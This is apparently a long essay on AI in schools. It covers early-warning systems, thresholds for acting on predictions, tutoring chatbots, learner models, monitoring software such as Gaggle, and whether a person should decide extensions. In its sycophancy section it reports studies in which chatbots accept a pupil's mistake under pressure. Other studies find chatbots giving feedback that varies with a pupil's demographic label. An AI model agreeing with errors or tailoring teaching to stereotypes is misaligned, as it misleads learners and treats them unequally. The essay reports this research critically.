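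None of this is a reason to let the software choose the punishment. It usually has only the teacher's account of the incident, and nobody has shown that its choices are fairer than a teacher's. In discipline, it may be most useful for checking past decisions. A district could have a model compare written accounts of similar incidents, with names removed, and list those that led to very different punishments. The head could then ask why one boy got a warning and another a suspension.

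### Who needs help?

In the physics example from Kieser and colleagues, an early-warning system finds 30 of the 50 students who fail an exam taken by 1,000. They call that only slightly better than tossing a coin, and the system "rather insufficient and unethical" in practice. The comparison is too harsh, because tossing a coin would identify about 25 of the failing students but also flag about 475 who go on to pass, while the system flags 50 who pass. A student flagged by the system is 7.5 times as likely to fail as the average student. The list can help teachers find some students they might have overlooked, but the 20 it misses are a serious problem if teachers trust it so much that they stop looking for pupils in trouble.

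Kieser and colleagues point out that flagged students can differ widely in risk. On average, 37.5% of them fail, but one might have a 90% chance of failing and another 25%. A teacher who sees only the words "at risk" can't tell them apart. Kieser and colleagues want systems to show how uncertain each prediction is, so that teachers would also know to look more closely at students who are predicted to pass but with low certainty.

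Even accurate predictions may not help pupils much. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo et al., 2023) used nearly a decade of data to evaluate a system that predicts which pupils will drop out. The system ranked pupils accurately by risk and may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had no benefit. The paper also argues that the state could have targeted help just as well by choosing schools and districts instead of individual pupils. If so, a school that already knows many of its pupils are struggling may gain more from another tutor than from more accurate predictions.

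### When a false alarm brings help

Suppose a college emails all 80 flagged students in the physics example to offer them extra tutoring. Of the 50 who would have passed anyway, some will ignore the email and others will get a few hours of help they didn't strictly need. If the college instead called 80 students to a misconduct hearing and 50 were innocent, the error rate would be the same, but the college would face a scandal.

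A simple rule shows how the consequences affect where to set the threshold. Let p be the probability that the student really has the problem, M the harm of missing it, and F the harm of a false alarm. Acting does less expected harm than waiting if:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If failing to help a struggling student is nine times as bad as tutoring one who would have passed, the college should offer help whenever the risk is above 10%. If punishing an honest student is nine times as bad as letting a cheat go, it should punish only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. People will disagree about the nines, and software can't settle that for them. But almost any reasonable choice gives a much lower threshold for an offer of tutoring than for a punishment. (With alerts about self-harm, both kinds of error can be serious.)

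A college could therefore let an early-warning system send offers of tutoring without a person approving each one. A student can turn the offer down, and a mistake does little harm. The case is stronger if staff are busy, because a struggling student may fail while waiting for someone to approve the offer.

The same flag becomes more dangerous when other people can see it. A teacher who sees that a girl has been flagged "at risk" may expect less of her, move her to an easier class or take an ordinary bad week as confirmation. The girl may never learn why she is being treated differently. If the college wants the flag to be used only to help students, it should decide who can see it, delete it when the course ends, and forbid its use in admissions and discipline.

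An early-warning system can also look inaccurate when the tutoring it prompts works. If 30 of 80 flagged students would fail an exam without tutoring, and tutoring gets 20 of them through, only 10 will fail and the system will seem to have been wrong about the other 70. To find out whether it was wrong or the tutoring worked, the college needs a comparison group. If it can tutor only half of the flagged students, it could choose that half by lottery and compare their results with those of the other half.

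## What ethical choices do tutoring chatbots make when no teacher is present?

A college may use a chatbot to give a struggling student extra tutoring, and the chatbot makes many small decisions with no teacher present. Suppose Nadia, who is 13, has to solve 4(x + 3) = 20 for homework and writes 4x + 3 = 20. The chatbot could point out that she forgot to multiply the 3, ask her what the 4 applies to, set her an easier problem, or praise her effort and show her the whole solution.

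If a tutoring chatbot gives a student, Nadia, the full solution to a homework problem, she can finish her homework but may learn nothing. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) reviewed 70 studies of language models in education and found risks including over-reliance and weaker independent learning. But if the chatbot answers every question with another question, Nadia may give up. Setting an easier problem presumes that she can't manage this one, and praise may leave her thinking her working was right when it wasn't. Each choice matters little by itself, but the chatbot may make thousands of them for her in a year.

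### How a tutoring system judges what a pupil knows

Older tutoring programs keep a learner model, a running estimate of which skills each pupil has. The classic method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, treats a skill as something a pupil either has or lacks, and stores the probability L that she has it. It also allows for luck: g is the chance of guessing correctly without the skill, and s is the chance of slipping up despite having it. After each answer, the program updates L:

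- after a correct answer, new L = L(1 − s) / [L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g]
- after a wrong answer, new L = Ls / [Ls + (1 − L)(1 − g)]

If L is 50%, g is 20% and s is 10%, a correct answer raises L to 82% and a wrong one lowers it to 11%. The full method then adds a little to L for what the pupil learned from the attempt. The program might keep setting Nadia similar problems until L passes 95%. Whoever chose that threshold decided how much practice she must do. A higher threshold would bore some pupils who already understand, and a lower one would move others on too soon.

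Newer learner models use small neural networks, which find patterns in thousands of pupils' answers. *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how well one of these and Llama 3 8B, a small language model, predicted whether pupils on an American maths platform would get their next question right. The researchers also tested a version of Llama they trained on other pupils' answers.

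| | Specialised model | Llama | Llama after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 64% | 72% |
| Share of wrong answers it predicted | 64% | 20% | 64% |
| Estimates that moved the wrong way | 41% | 50% | 45% |

AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The untrained Llama predicted that nearly every answer would be correct. Predicting this for every answer would have been 59% accurate. A tutor that relied on this model would often move pupils on before they were ready.

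The last row shows how often an estimate fell after a correct answer or rose after a wrong one. This happened 41% of the time with the specialised model, so a teacher shouldn't treat its estimates of a pupil as fact either.

Llama was at a disadvantage in the test because it was given question numbers and skill names but not the questions. A chatbot helping Nadia would have the line she got wrong. Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026) included the questions in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, and their specialised models were still more accurate (72–73%) than GPT-4o-mini (59%) or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (66.5%). Predicting that every answer would be correct would also have scored 66.5%. Most of these researchers work for Eedi, a tutoring company, and neither study tested a large, current language model.

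A tutor also has to use what it knows about a pupil. Hooshyar and colleagues describe an experiment by Borchers and Shou, who took 75 real tutoring situations and removed one piece of information at a time before asking three language models to respond. The responses changed noticeably only when the pupil's wrong steps were missing, so the models made little use of the other information.

*Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing* (2026) recommends combining a learner model, which tracks what Nadia knows, with a language model, which talks to her. Cost is no obstacle, since Bhattacharyya and colleagues estimate that running their specialised models for 100,000 pupils would cost less than $2 a year.

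### Correcting a pupil who doesn't want to hear it

Nadia might reply, "My notes say I'm right." Developers train chatbots partly on what users like, and users like agreement. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would stick to a correction under pressure. Its dialogues covered 360 common misconceptions in six subjects. The simulated pupil appealed to notes or a teacher, begged not to be told they were wrong, or defended the mistake with advanced jargon that didn't apply.

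Both models sometimes accepted the mistake. Jargon was less likely to sway GPT-5.2 than appeals to authority or sympathy were, but it often swayed Claude. These failures are hard to count because a gentle correction can look like polite agreement, and the two automated judges sometimes disagreed.

Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge a case for softness. Blunt correction makes some pupils give up, and a tutor may have good reason to follow a teacher's methods. But a chatbot can be gentle with Nadia and still tell her that the 4 multiplies the 3. If it tells her she is right, she will probably make the same mistake in the exam.

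When a chatbot is swayed by the answers students suggest, weaker pupils lose the most. In *Check My Work?* (2025), a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, was up to 15% more accurate when a student suggested the right answer, and less accurate when the student suggested a wrong one. A pupil who understands the topic therefore gets more accurate help than one who doesn't. More capable models tend to be less easily swayed, according to the paper.

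### Does a tutor treat pupils differently because of who they are?

Pupils tell chatbots about themselves, and a school may add details from their records. Researchers test whether these details change the teaching by keeping the work the same and varying only the description of the pupil.

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on the same 600 essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The models gave more praise and less criticism when told that the writer was Black, Hispanic, Asian, female or had a learning disability. Pupils described as white got more comments on evidence and the structure of their argument. For pupils described as still learning English, the models focused on spelling and grammar. Words typical of that feedback rose from 4.9% to 8.7% of the words in the comments, not counting common words and words about the essay topic. Some increase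 was inevitable because the researchers picked those words for being more common in that group's feedback, but this increase is large.

Although help with grammar may be just what someone learning English needs, the essay had the same grammatical mistakes whichever label it carried, and the other pupils got more advice on their ideas. Tan and colleagues also cite evidence that teachers over-praise minority students and hold back criticism, so a human tutor wouldn't necessarily do better.

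In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked four models to explain maths and science problems to invented students in India and the United States. All four wrote more simply for students from low-income families, and most did so for disabled students. GPT-4o-mini wrote at a grade 10.6 reading level for low-income American students and grade 11.2 for high-income ones. The gap reached 2.55 grades between the most and least privileged combinations of characteristics. Differences by race, caste and gender were mostly not statistically significant.

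A simpler explanation isn't always worse. The reading-level formulas count features such as long words and long sentences, which a good teacher might avoid with any student. The models also had to tailor the explanation to the student without any information about the student's ability, so they could use only the student's background. But a student could still lose out. In one published example, both explanations had the same length limit, and the simpler one used all its space on basic concepts, while the other reached the answer.

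These two studies looked at single replies from models that are now fairly old. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) tested whole conversations between five AI tutors and a simulated pupil. They scored, for example, whether the tutor spotted mistakes, gave away the answer or suggested a useful next step. Then they compared conversations about the same problem in which the tutor had different information about the pupil. On their scale, 0 means no consistent difference between two groups and 1 means that every difference favours the same group.

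The gaps were largest in physics, where telling the tutor the pupil's first language produced an average gap of 0.28 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.21 for GPT-5-mini. Gender and family income mattered less. The more capable tutors were no fairer than the weakest.

The smaller gaps may be due to chance. The averages ignore which group did better, so random differences alone would push them above zero. GPT-5-mini worked on only 150 physics problems, and with so few, a fair tutor would still have an average gap of about 0.08, or more if many conversations tied. The two largest gaps are well above that, but the averages don't show which group got the worse teaching. Real pupils might also react differently from the simulated pupil.

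The obvious precaution is to leave a pupil's background out of the tutor's instructions. Tan and colleagues found that the labels often affected feedback about ten times as much as the real characteristics of the writers and essays. Names had smaller and less consistent effects in that study, though names alone produced gaps in physics in Zhao and colleagues' study. If a pupil has a disability that affects learning, the school could describe the help she needs, such as short instructions and extra time, without naming the diagnosis. The tutor would then have less reason to assume she also needs easier ideas.

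### Feedback that passes through a teacher

A school can also put a teacher between the chatbot and the pupil. In *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a writing platform used by 10,195 pupils at 120 schools over two years. A pupil submits a draft, a language model suggests improvements, and a teacher edits the suggestions before the pupil sees them and revises. They analysed 57,954 essays, half first drafts and half revisions.

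About 58% of the suggestions that reached pupils came from the model largely unchanged, and teachers had written or substantially rewritten the other 42%. Pupils took up 92% of the teachers' suggestions and 85% of the model's, though they couldn't tell which were which. The marks teachers gave rose from 75.2 for the first draft to 80.3 for the second. The study had no control group, and most writing improves with a second attempt, so the platform may account for only part of the gain.

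The suggestions also affected the moral content of the essays. Revised drafts expressed slightly less anger and disgust and more joy, trust and care. Wang and colleagues call this a shift towards "pro-social" narratives. Almost all the suggestions about moral content (98.9%) came from the model. The school should decide whether it wants this shift, since a pupil writing about being bullied may have good reason to sound angry.

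It isn't clear how closely the teachers checked the model's suggestions. Those who wrote feedback from scratch made about four suggestions on average, while those who started from the model's list made about 0.1 changes. Wang and colleagues present this as a nearly 40-fold reduction in work. The small number of changes could mean that the suggestions were good, or that busy teachers passed them on without much thought.

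### When a pupil confides in a chatbot

Mert, the Turkish pupil who hinted at harmful habits in an essay, had a teacher to read it. Suppose he instead tells a chatbot late at night that he has been cutting himself and asks it not to tell anyone.

There are good reasons to keep Mert's secret. He may have chosen the chatbot because he thought it wouldn't report him, and if it does, he may never confide in anyone again. An alert could also reach the wrong person. If a girl says her father hits her, a message to her parents could put her in greater danger. But Mert may be unable to judge how much danger he is in, and he could die if the chatbot keeps his secret.

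A teacher has less freedom to choose. In England, official safeguarding guidance tells school staff never to promise a child confidentiality about abuse, and to pass concerns to the member of staff responsible for child protection. American states generally require teachers to report suspected abuse to the authorities. A teacher can still listen, explain who needs to know and why, and stay with the pupil while it happens. A chatbot has no such duty of its own, and one that Mert uses at home may not know his name or school.

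Companies have taken different approaches with minors. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that can alert a parent whose account is linked if the system and a human reviewer detect signs of acute distress. Two months later, Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s. An alert may bring help quickly, but only if the parent has linked the accounts and is safe to tell. Banning open-ended chat avoids bad advice, though teenagers can lie about their age or use another chatbot.

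Chatbots handle the clearest cases best. In 2025, RAND researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide. None directly answered the most dangerous questions, but the chatbots did not reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. The study tested single questions on models that are now old. Pupils more often hint, as Mert did in his essay, and may mention something serious only after an hour of talking about homework.

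A tutor that a school supplies can do better than a general chatbot because the school knows who its pupils are. It could tell them at the start which kinds of message it will pass on and to whom, and send those messages to a trained member of staff instead of automatically telling parents. This would fit the principle in Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessments* that when AI triggers actions that significantly affect people, it should not be the main source of information for the decision. After an alert, the member of staff would talk to Mert and then decide what to do.

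### Software that reads pupils' writing

Many American schools use software that scans pupils' emails, documents and chats on school accounts for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence. One of the best-known products is Gaggle, which about 1,500 school districts use, according to the digital rights group EFF.

The most detailed figures come from Lawrence, Kansas. Fortune (2025) published an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle reported to the district in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nothing to worry about, including over 200 from homework. Pupils in a photography class had to explain themselves to the principal because Gaggle had flagged their pictures for nudity, though the pupils said there was none.

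Gaggle says trained safety professionals remove false positives before an alert reaches a school, according to the AI Incident Database. If so, the false alarms in Lawrence had already passed a human check. A lawsuit by students there alleges that the company outsources this work to contractors, but in either case the first person to read a pupil's private writing may be a stranger.

About 400 of the alerts in Lawrence, or one in three, weren't dismissed. By the rule for setting thresholds in the previous section, responding to every alert is justified if missing a real case is more than twice as bad as acting on a false alarm. That is easily true if the response is a quiet talk with a counsellor, but much less clear if it involves a police officer. Children have been arrested over jokes that monitoring software picked up.

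In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle alerts concerned nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of the district's enrolment. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four, and one girl there had to see the principal about a mildly violent scene in a short story. Some staff think even false alarms are useful. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* quotes a counsellor who says the alerts let her meet students she might not otherwise have met.

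Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. EFF calls the company's way of counting "shaky" and points out that Gaggle's secrecy makes its software hard to evaluate. Some alerts have probably saved lives, but nobody can tell how many from the alerts alone, because many of the pupils would have survived anyway or got help from someone else. A better test would compare rates of serious self-harm in districts that adopted the software early and similar districts that adopted it later. It would need many districts, because deaths are rare.

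Monitoring may also lead pupils who never trigger an alert to stop writing honestly or move to accounts the school can't see. *Schools are using AI to monitor students on provided laptops* cites a counsellor who thinks Gaggle is good at catching suicide and self-harm risks but says students then look for workarounds. The records can also leak. Newsday reports that journalists investigating the software were accidentally given almost 3,500 sensitive student documents, which anyone with the link could read.

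The students suing the Lawrence district call the monitoring "drag-net searches", according to the Lawrence Journal-World. The district asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because it no longer used Gaggle. Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the district had switched to a similar product from another company.

### Is a chatbot better than no adult?

The best argument for letting chatbots tutor and listen is that many pupils would otherwise have nobody to help them. A school counsellor isn't available at two in the morning, and few families can afford a private tutor. Some pupils also find it easier to tell a machine something embarrassing.

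Chatbots can give a struggling pupil good support. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), people with teaching experience compared AI and human tutors' text replies on school maths problems without knowing which was which. They rated the AI higher for engagement, empathy, guidance and conciseness. On empathy, 80% preferred the AI more often than the human tutors. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* describes two randomised trials in which AI built into live maths tutoring improved results. In one, though, a human tutor reviewed the AI's replies before pupils saw them, so that trial doesn't show what a chatbot achieves alone.

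The argument is strong for maths homework. A tutor that is occasionally wrong can still be much better than spending an evening stuck on one equation, and a teacher can correct Nadia's algebra the next day.

A chatbot's effect on pupils in danger depends on whether they would otherwise have told an adult or nobody. In an invented example, 30 of 100 pupils in serious distress would tell an adult if there were no chatbot. With a chatbot, 10 of those 30 talk to it instead, as do 40 who would have told nobody. If the chatbot gets more than 10 of these 50 pupils to an adult, more pupils reach help than before, but if it gets fewer than 10 there, the total falls.

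A warm reply alone doesn't meet that standard. The chatbot has to keep suggesting a particular person to contact, offer to help write the first message, and stay in the conversation if the pupil says no. The school has to make sure someone reads the message in the morning.

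## If a machine judged as well as a teacher, why should a person still decide?

Hannah, a second-year university student, has an essay due in eight days when the grandmother who brought her up dies. She asks for ten extra days. The university allows extensions of up to two weeks after the death of a parent, sibling, partner or child, and lets the tutor decide in the case of other deaths.

Hannah's case and the machine in it are invented. Suppose the machine and her tutor would both give her the ten days, and that over hundreds of such requests the machine is right as often as tutors are. Current models mark some exam answers about as well as examiners do, but their verdicts on hard moral cases still depend too much on wording for a university to assume this. We assume it here to separate the question of who should decide from the question of who judges better.

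Sometimes it hardly matters who decides. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) says that a cancer patient may care only about getting the most accurate diagnosis, whether it comes from software or a doctor. But he thinks a criminal sentenced by a robot judge would lose something important even if the sentence was fairer. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) also says that people have reason to choose their own partner, even if a parent or a data analyst would choose better.

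Much of this debate is about judges, doctors and soldiers. A tutor has less power than a judge but often knows the person better.

### The case for delegation

People who would let the machine decide can argue as follows:

1. Students in the same position should get the same decision, and it should be the right one as often as possible.
2. A well-designed system would be more consistent than tutors and at least as accurate.
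3. The way someone reaches a decision matters only if it affects the result.
4. So the system should decide.

Tasioulas quotes two legal scholars with similar views about courts. Eugene Volokh would in principle accept an AI judge if its written judgments persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as those of human judges. Richard Susskind says it is a fallacy to assume that a machine must copy people's methods to do their work.

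There is strong evidence that people judge inconsistently. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation in judgements "noise", and Hannah could suffer from all three kinds they describe. Her tutor might be stricter than other tutors. He might read her email straight after three dubious excuses. Or he might be generous about deaths in general but suspicious of students who miss seminars, as Hannah does. In the American asylum system, which allocated cases at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%.

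Simple formulas have often made better predictions than experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in almost all of them. In 2000, Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were substantially better in at most 16% of the studies.

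People can also inspect a written rule, which they can't do with the private rules of 40 tutors. If the university wrote down that a grandparent who raised a student counts as a parent, the students' union could notice that the rule leaves out foster carers and get it changed for everyone.

Leaving decisions to a worse judge harms students. Suppose that tutors wrongly refuse extensions to 12 bereaved students a year and an AI system would wrongly refuse 4. If the university keeps the decision with tutors because it values human judgement, eight more students a year are wrongly refused. They may well be the students whom tutors find hardest to believe.

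This case is limited because Meehl's evidence is about predictions that researchers could check, such as whether a patient relapsed, but no later event will show whether Hannah deserved ten days. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) is sympathetic to machine decisions but would not use them where there is no suitable outcome to predict or the decision requires a morally charged judgement.

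A fixed formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, but a chatbot may not, and two bereaved students will never send it identical emails. A university that wants a uniform, readable rule should probably write one instead of having a language model decide case by case.

Not all variation is a mistake, either. Tasioulas argues that when values conflict, there may be several acceptable decisions and no single best one. One tutor might give Hannah seven days and another ten, and both could be right. But this doesn't excuse a tutor who gives ten days to students he likes and seven to the others. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object to the assumption that people decide so badly that machines must be an improvement. They say that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

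### Someone to answer for the decision

Now suppose that the machine refuses Hannah's request. The argument from answerability applies most clearly to a refusal:

1. Whoever decides against a student owes her real reasons, a willingness to think again, and an apology if the decision was wrong.
2. Only someone who made the judgement and can take the blame for it can give her all of these.
3. A machine can't take blame or make a sincere apology.
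4. So a person should decide.

Tasioulas sees several obstacles to getting real reasons from a machine. The supplier may keep the explanation secret, or have none. If there is one, it may be too technical for Hannah to follow, or the wrong kind of explanation. For example, researchers found that a system trained to tell wolves from huskies relied on whether the picture contained snow. The stated reasons may also not be the real ones. Hannah might receive a thoughtful letter about fairness when the system had turned her down because her email did not contain the word "parent".

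Better technology might remove these obstacles, but Tasioulas thinks a machine still wouldn't commit to a decision and stand behind it as a human judge does. People can value that commitment even when they lose.

The people who chose, designed and installed the machine can answer for it. Tasioulas accepts that this is vitally important, but says it is a different kind of responsibility from answering for a judgement. The head of department could apologise to Hannah for buying a bad system, but not for misjudging her, because the machine made the judgement.

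Human tutors often fall short of the ideal too. A tutor may give reasons he thought of after deciding, or refuse to discuss the decision. Tasioulas replies that a proper answer is at least possible from a person, but that is little comfort to a student whose tutor never responds.

A better reply is that most of what the university owes Hannah comes after the decision. If the machine grants her the ten days, she has nothing to complain about and needs no apology. If it refuses, and a tutor then reads her request afresh, gives his own reasons and is free to overturn the refusal, the decision becomes his. The argument therefore supports having a person take over refusals, but not necessarily having one make every decision.

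But the tutor has to do more than sign. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a tool planned in Nevada that uses hearing transcripts and documents to recommend rulings on unemployment benefits. A referee reviews each recommendation and signs it if they agree. The aim is to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. A referee who spent five minutes on a ruling could take the blame for it, but might struggle to explain it to the person who lost.

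### Deciding for the right reasons

A decision can be correct and still seem defective because of how someone reached it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, use this idea against weapons that choose their own targets. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever makes a life-and-death decision should make it for the reasons that justify it.
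2. A machine can't act for moral reasons, because it doesn't grasp any.
3. So there is something wrong with leaving the decision to a machine, even if it chooses correctly.

Purves and colleagues compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier who follows every rule of war but is unmoved by the value of the lives he spares. Most people would be uneasy about an army of such soldiers. They don't think this unease settles the matter, because a machine that made far fewer mistakes might still be the better choice.

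The sociopathic soldier has a milder counterpart in education. Two tutors give Hannah ten days. One understands that she can't write an essay while arranging a funeral, and the other wants to clear his inbox. If Hannah learned the second tutor's motive, she might be hurt, even though she got what she asked for.

*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either, so a weapon that can't act for the wrong reasons may be morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. Similarly, a machine can't refuse Hannah out of spite, though it could still treat her unfairly if it had learned from spiteful tutors' decisions. Another reply, *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also rejects the argument as unsound.

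Even if machines can't grasp reasons now, they may later. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would have to make the same moral distinctions as soldiers and respond appropriately when people blame them. A model that passed the tests of moral competence that Haas and colleagues propose would be responding to reasons in at least one sense. Whether that is enough depends on whether acting for a reason also requires awareness or feeling, which tests of the model's answers can't settle.

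The argument is fairly weak for deadline extensions. Universities rarely ask why a tutor granted one, and Hannah mainly needs the time. A tutor's reasons matter more for predicting how he will decide the next, less familiar case.

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), makes a related argument about high-stakes decisions, such as those made by judges and doctors. She says that respecting someone's dignity requires a person to take responsibility for the decision, aware of what it will mean for that individual's life, even if a machine is as accurate as a human expert. A university that expelled Hannah by automated email would fail to show her this respect, even if she deserved expulsion. It is less plausible that moving a deadline requires a person to take responsibility in this way.

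Susienka also objects that a machine judges people by statistics about others rather than as individuals. She goes too far in saying that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. A tutor, too, draws on his experience of other students when he decides whether to believe Hannah, and a language model can at least read her account.

### Knowing the student

Nel Noddings, an American philosopher of education, put caring relationships at the centre of ethics in her 1984 book *Caring*. In her account, the person who cares pays close attention to someone else's needs and is moved to help, and the other person recognises the care. Applied to Hannah's tutor, the argument is:

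1. Good decisions about a student come from attention to her as a particular person, in a relationship to which she can respond.
2. A machine has no such relationship with her.
3. So its decisions lack something that a good teacher's decisions have, even when the result is the same.

Dron and George (2026), in *A matter of principle*, add that teachers have power over their students and an explicit duty of care, which most occupations lack. They also say that a chatbot has no stable identity, because a single prompt can change it. Wheeler (2025), in *AI, Assessment, and the Automation of Judgement*, takes a similar view of marking, which he sees as a way of attending to students as well as measuring their work. He accepts that teachers can be biased and inconsistent, but thinks that dialogue and reflection can hold them to account.

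Selwyn, in *The rise of automated teaching technologies*, imagines a system that tells a teacher whether to first help a struggling girl who rarely attends or a boy at the top of the class. He reports that most teachers quickly get frustrated with such dilemmas and call them insultingly simple. Before deciding, they want to know about the pupils' personalities and home lives, what sort of day everyone has had, the task and the time of year.

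This could mean that no machine should decide, or only that this one needs more information. Meehl himself allowed for facts that a formula leaves out. In his best-known example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Hannah's grandmother raised her, which is the same kind of fact. Her tutor may already know it, and the university's list of relatives doesn't cover it.

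The university could put the question on a form, but it can't ask about everything. Selwyn argues that some of what guides a teacher is intuition or a feel for the class, which may be impossible to record. Even if a school could record every argument at home and every time a pupil cried at break, few pupils would want it to keep such a file. Giving a machine everything a good teacher knows about pupils could seriously threaten their privacy.

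But teachers don't know all their students equally well. A teacher may give the benefit of the doubt to a confident student who chats after seminars, but know a quiet one in a lecture course of 300 only by name. Meehl also worried that experts would find too many exceptions and overrule the formula too often. A form that asks all bereaved students about who brought them up may be fairer than relying on what each tutor happens to know.

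The tutor can care for Hannah without controlling her deadline. If a system grants the extension in a minute, he could use the time he saves to ask how she is, provided the system notifies him of the death. Otherwise he might never hear of it. Some students would also prefer not to discuss their grief with the person who will mark their essay. Care is therefore a good reason for tutors to stay in touch with their students, but a weaker reason for leaving every extension to them.

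### Taking the answer on trust

Deferring to a machine could also be bad for teachers. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that there is more to moral judgement than reaching the right verdict. People should also understand why it is right, which includes being able to explain it in their own words and apply the same reasons to similar cases. The argument can be put like this:

1. Teachers need to understand the reasons for their moral decisions.
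2. A teacher who takes a machine's verdict on trust may know what to do without understanding why.
3. So teachers should work out such decisions for themselves.

Suppose Hannah's tutor pastes her request into a chatbot, reads "grant ten days" and grants them. A week later, another student's childhood friend dies. The tutor got Hannah's case right but is no better prepared to judge the new case.

One reply is that teachers already rely on other people's moral judgement. New tutors ask experienced colleagues, and everyone follows rules that someone else wrote. Advice can also improve a teacher's understanding if it comes with reasons and she weighs them. She can therefore accept Hills's argument and still ask for a second opinion, as long as she examines it before accepting it.

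It is also hard to justify making Hannah wait longer, or risk a worse decision, so that her tutor can understand ethics better. Patients accept something similar when trainee doctors treat them under supervision, because future patients will need experienced doctors. Whether future students will need tutors with experience of moral decisions depends on what happens to the skill of making them.

People develop practical wisdom by making decisions and living with the results, so they may lose it if machines decide for them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this danger "moral deskilling". Tasioulas fears that people would also become less able to scrutinise the machines. He doubts that discussing hypothetical cases trains people as well as making real decisions.

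Tutors could quickly lose practice at making these decisions. In a department where 20 tutors handle 40 bereavement requests a year, each would decide about two. If a system settled 90% of the requests, each tutor would decide about one every five years, and it would probably be unusually difficult because the system would have handled the easier ones.

But tutors make many other moral decisions, such as how to handle an argument in class or how blunt to be about a poor draft, so losing one kind might not weaken their judgement much. Vallor also thinks that technology could strengthen moral skills if people designed it to. Her warning is a prediction based on how people acquire skills, so a university that automates decisions about extensions could test it by having tutors judge a few old cases each year and checking whether the reasons they give get worse.

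### Does Hannah have a right to a human decision?

If these arguments succeed, students might have a right to insist that a person decides. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes a project in which Tasioulas is developing such a right as a possible new human right. His work on the rule of law suggests this argument for it:

1. Officials respect people as reasoning beings when they use their own reason to decide serious matters about them.
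2. A machine has no such capacity, so it can't take part in this mutual recognition.
3. So people have a claim to a human decision on serious matters.

Huq considers four possible grounds for the right:

- machines might be less accurate across the whole population;
- people have an interest in taking part in the decision and giving their side;
- machines might reason badly or ignore individual circumstances;
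- machine decisions might harm society more widely.

He concludes that none of these justifies a general right to a human decision. People also take part in machine decisions, but at a different stage, when they design the system. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would include protections for privacy, equality and due process. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his proposal as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

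Huq and Tasioulas may disagree less about Hannah than this suggests. Huq rejects the general right but would not let machines make morally charged judgements. If deciding how much a grandmother's death should count is such a judgement, he too would leave it to a person.

The right to a human decision could be too broad. According to a talk abstract on OxTalks, an events site at Oxford University, the right can be justified but "may give us considerably more than we bargained for". If it covered every decision about a student, someone could demand that a lecturer re-mark a multiple-choice quiz by hand. The speaker suggests that wider principles of justice may often achieve more than an individual right.

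A right to a human decision also doesn't guarantee that the human will judge well. Hannah might be better off with the machine if her tutor dislikes her. Susienka, who supports the right, would let people choose an AI decision, for instance if they have faced a pattern of bias. But Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who says the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even when they know a human might make more errors.

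Letting students choose between the machine and a tutor seems fair, provided they can use either one. If the machine answers in a minute and the tutor takes two weeks, Hannah can't wait for her tutor, because her essay is due in eight days.

### What better models would change

Some of these arguments depend on the faults of current systems, and others would apply to a machine that never made a mistake.

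| Argument for a human decision | What better models could fix | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Unclear or invented reasons | No person has judged the student or stands behind the decision |
| Right reasons | Decisions that depend on irrelevant details | Doubt about whether the machine grasps reasons at all |
| Knowledge of the student | Failure to use the facts it has | Facts that nobody recorded, or that a school shouldn't record |
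| Care | Cold or clumsy replies | The student's need for a relationship with a person |
| Moral deference | Verdicts without useful reasons | Teachers who accept the verdict without thinking |
| Loss of skill | Little, unless the model also trains teachers | Less practice, since teachers have less cause to disagree with a better machine |
| Right to a human decision | Objections about accuracy and bias | The claim that dignity requires a human judge |

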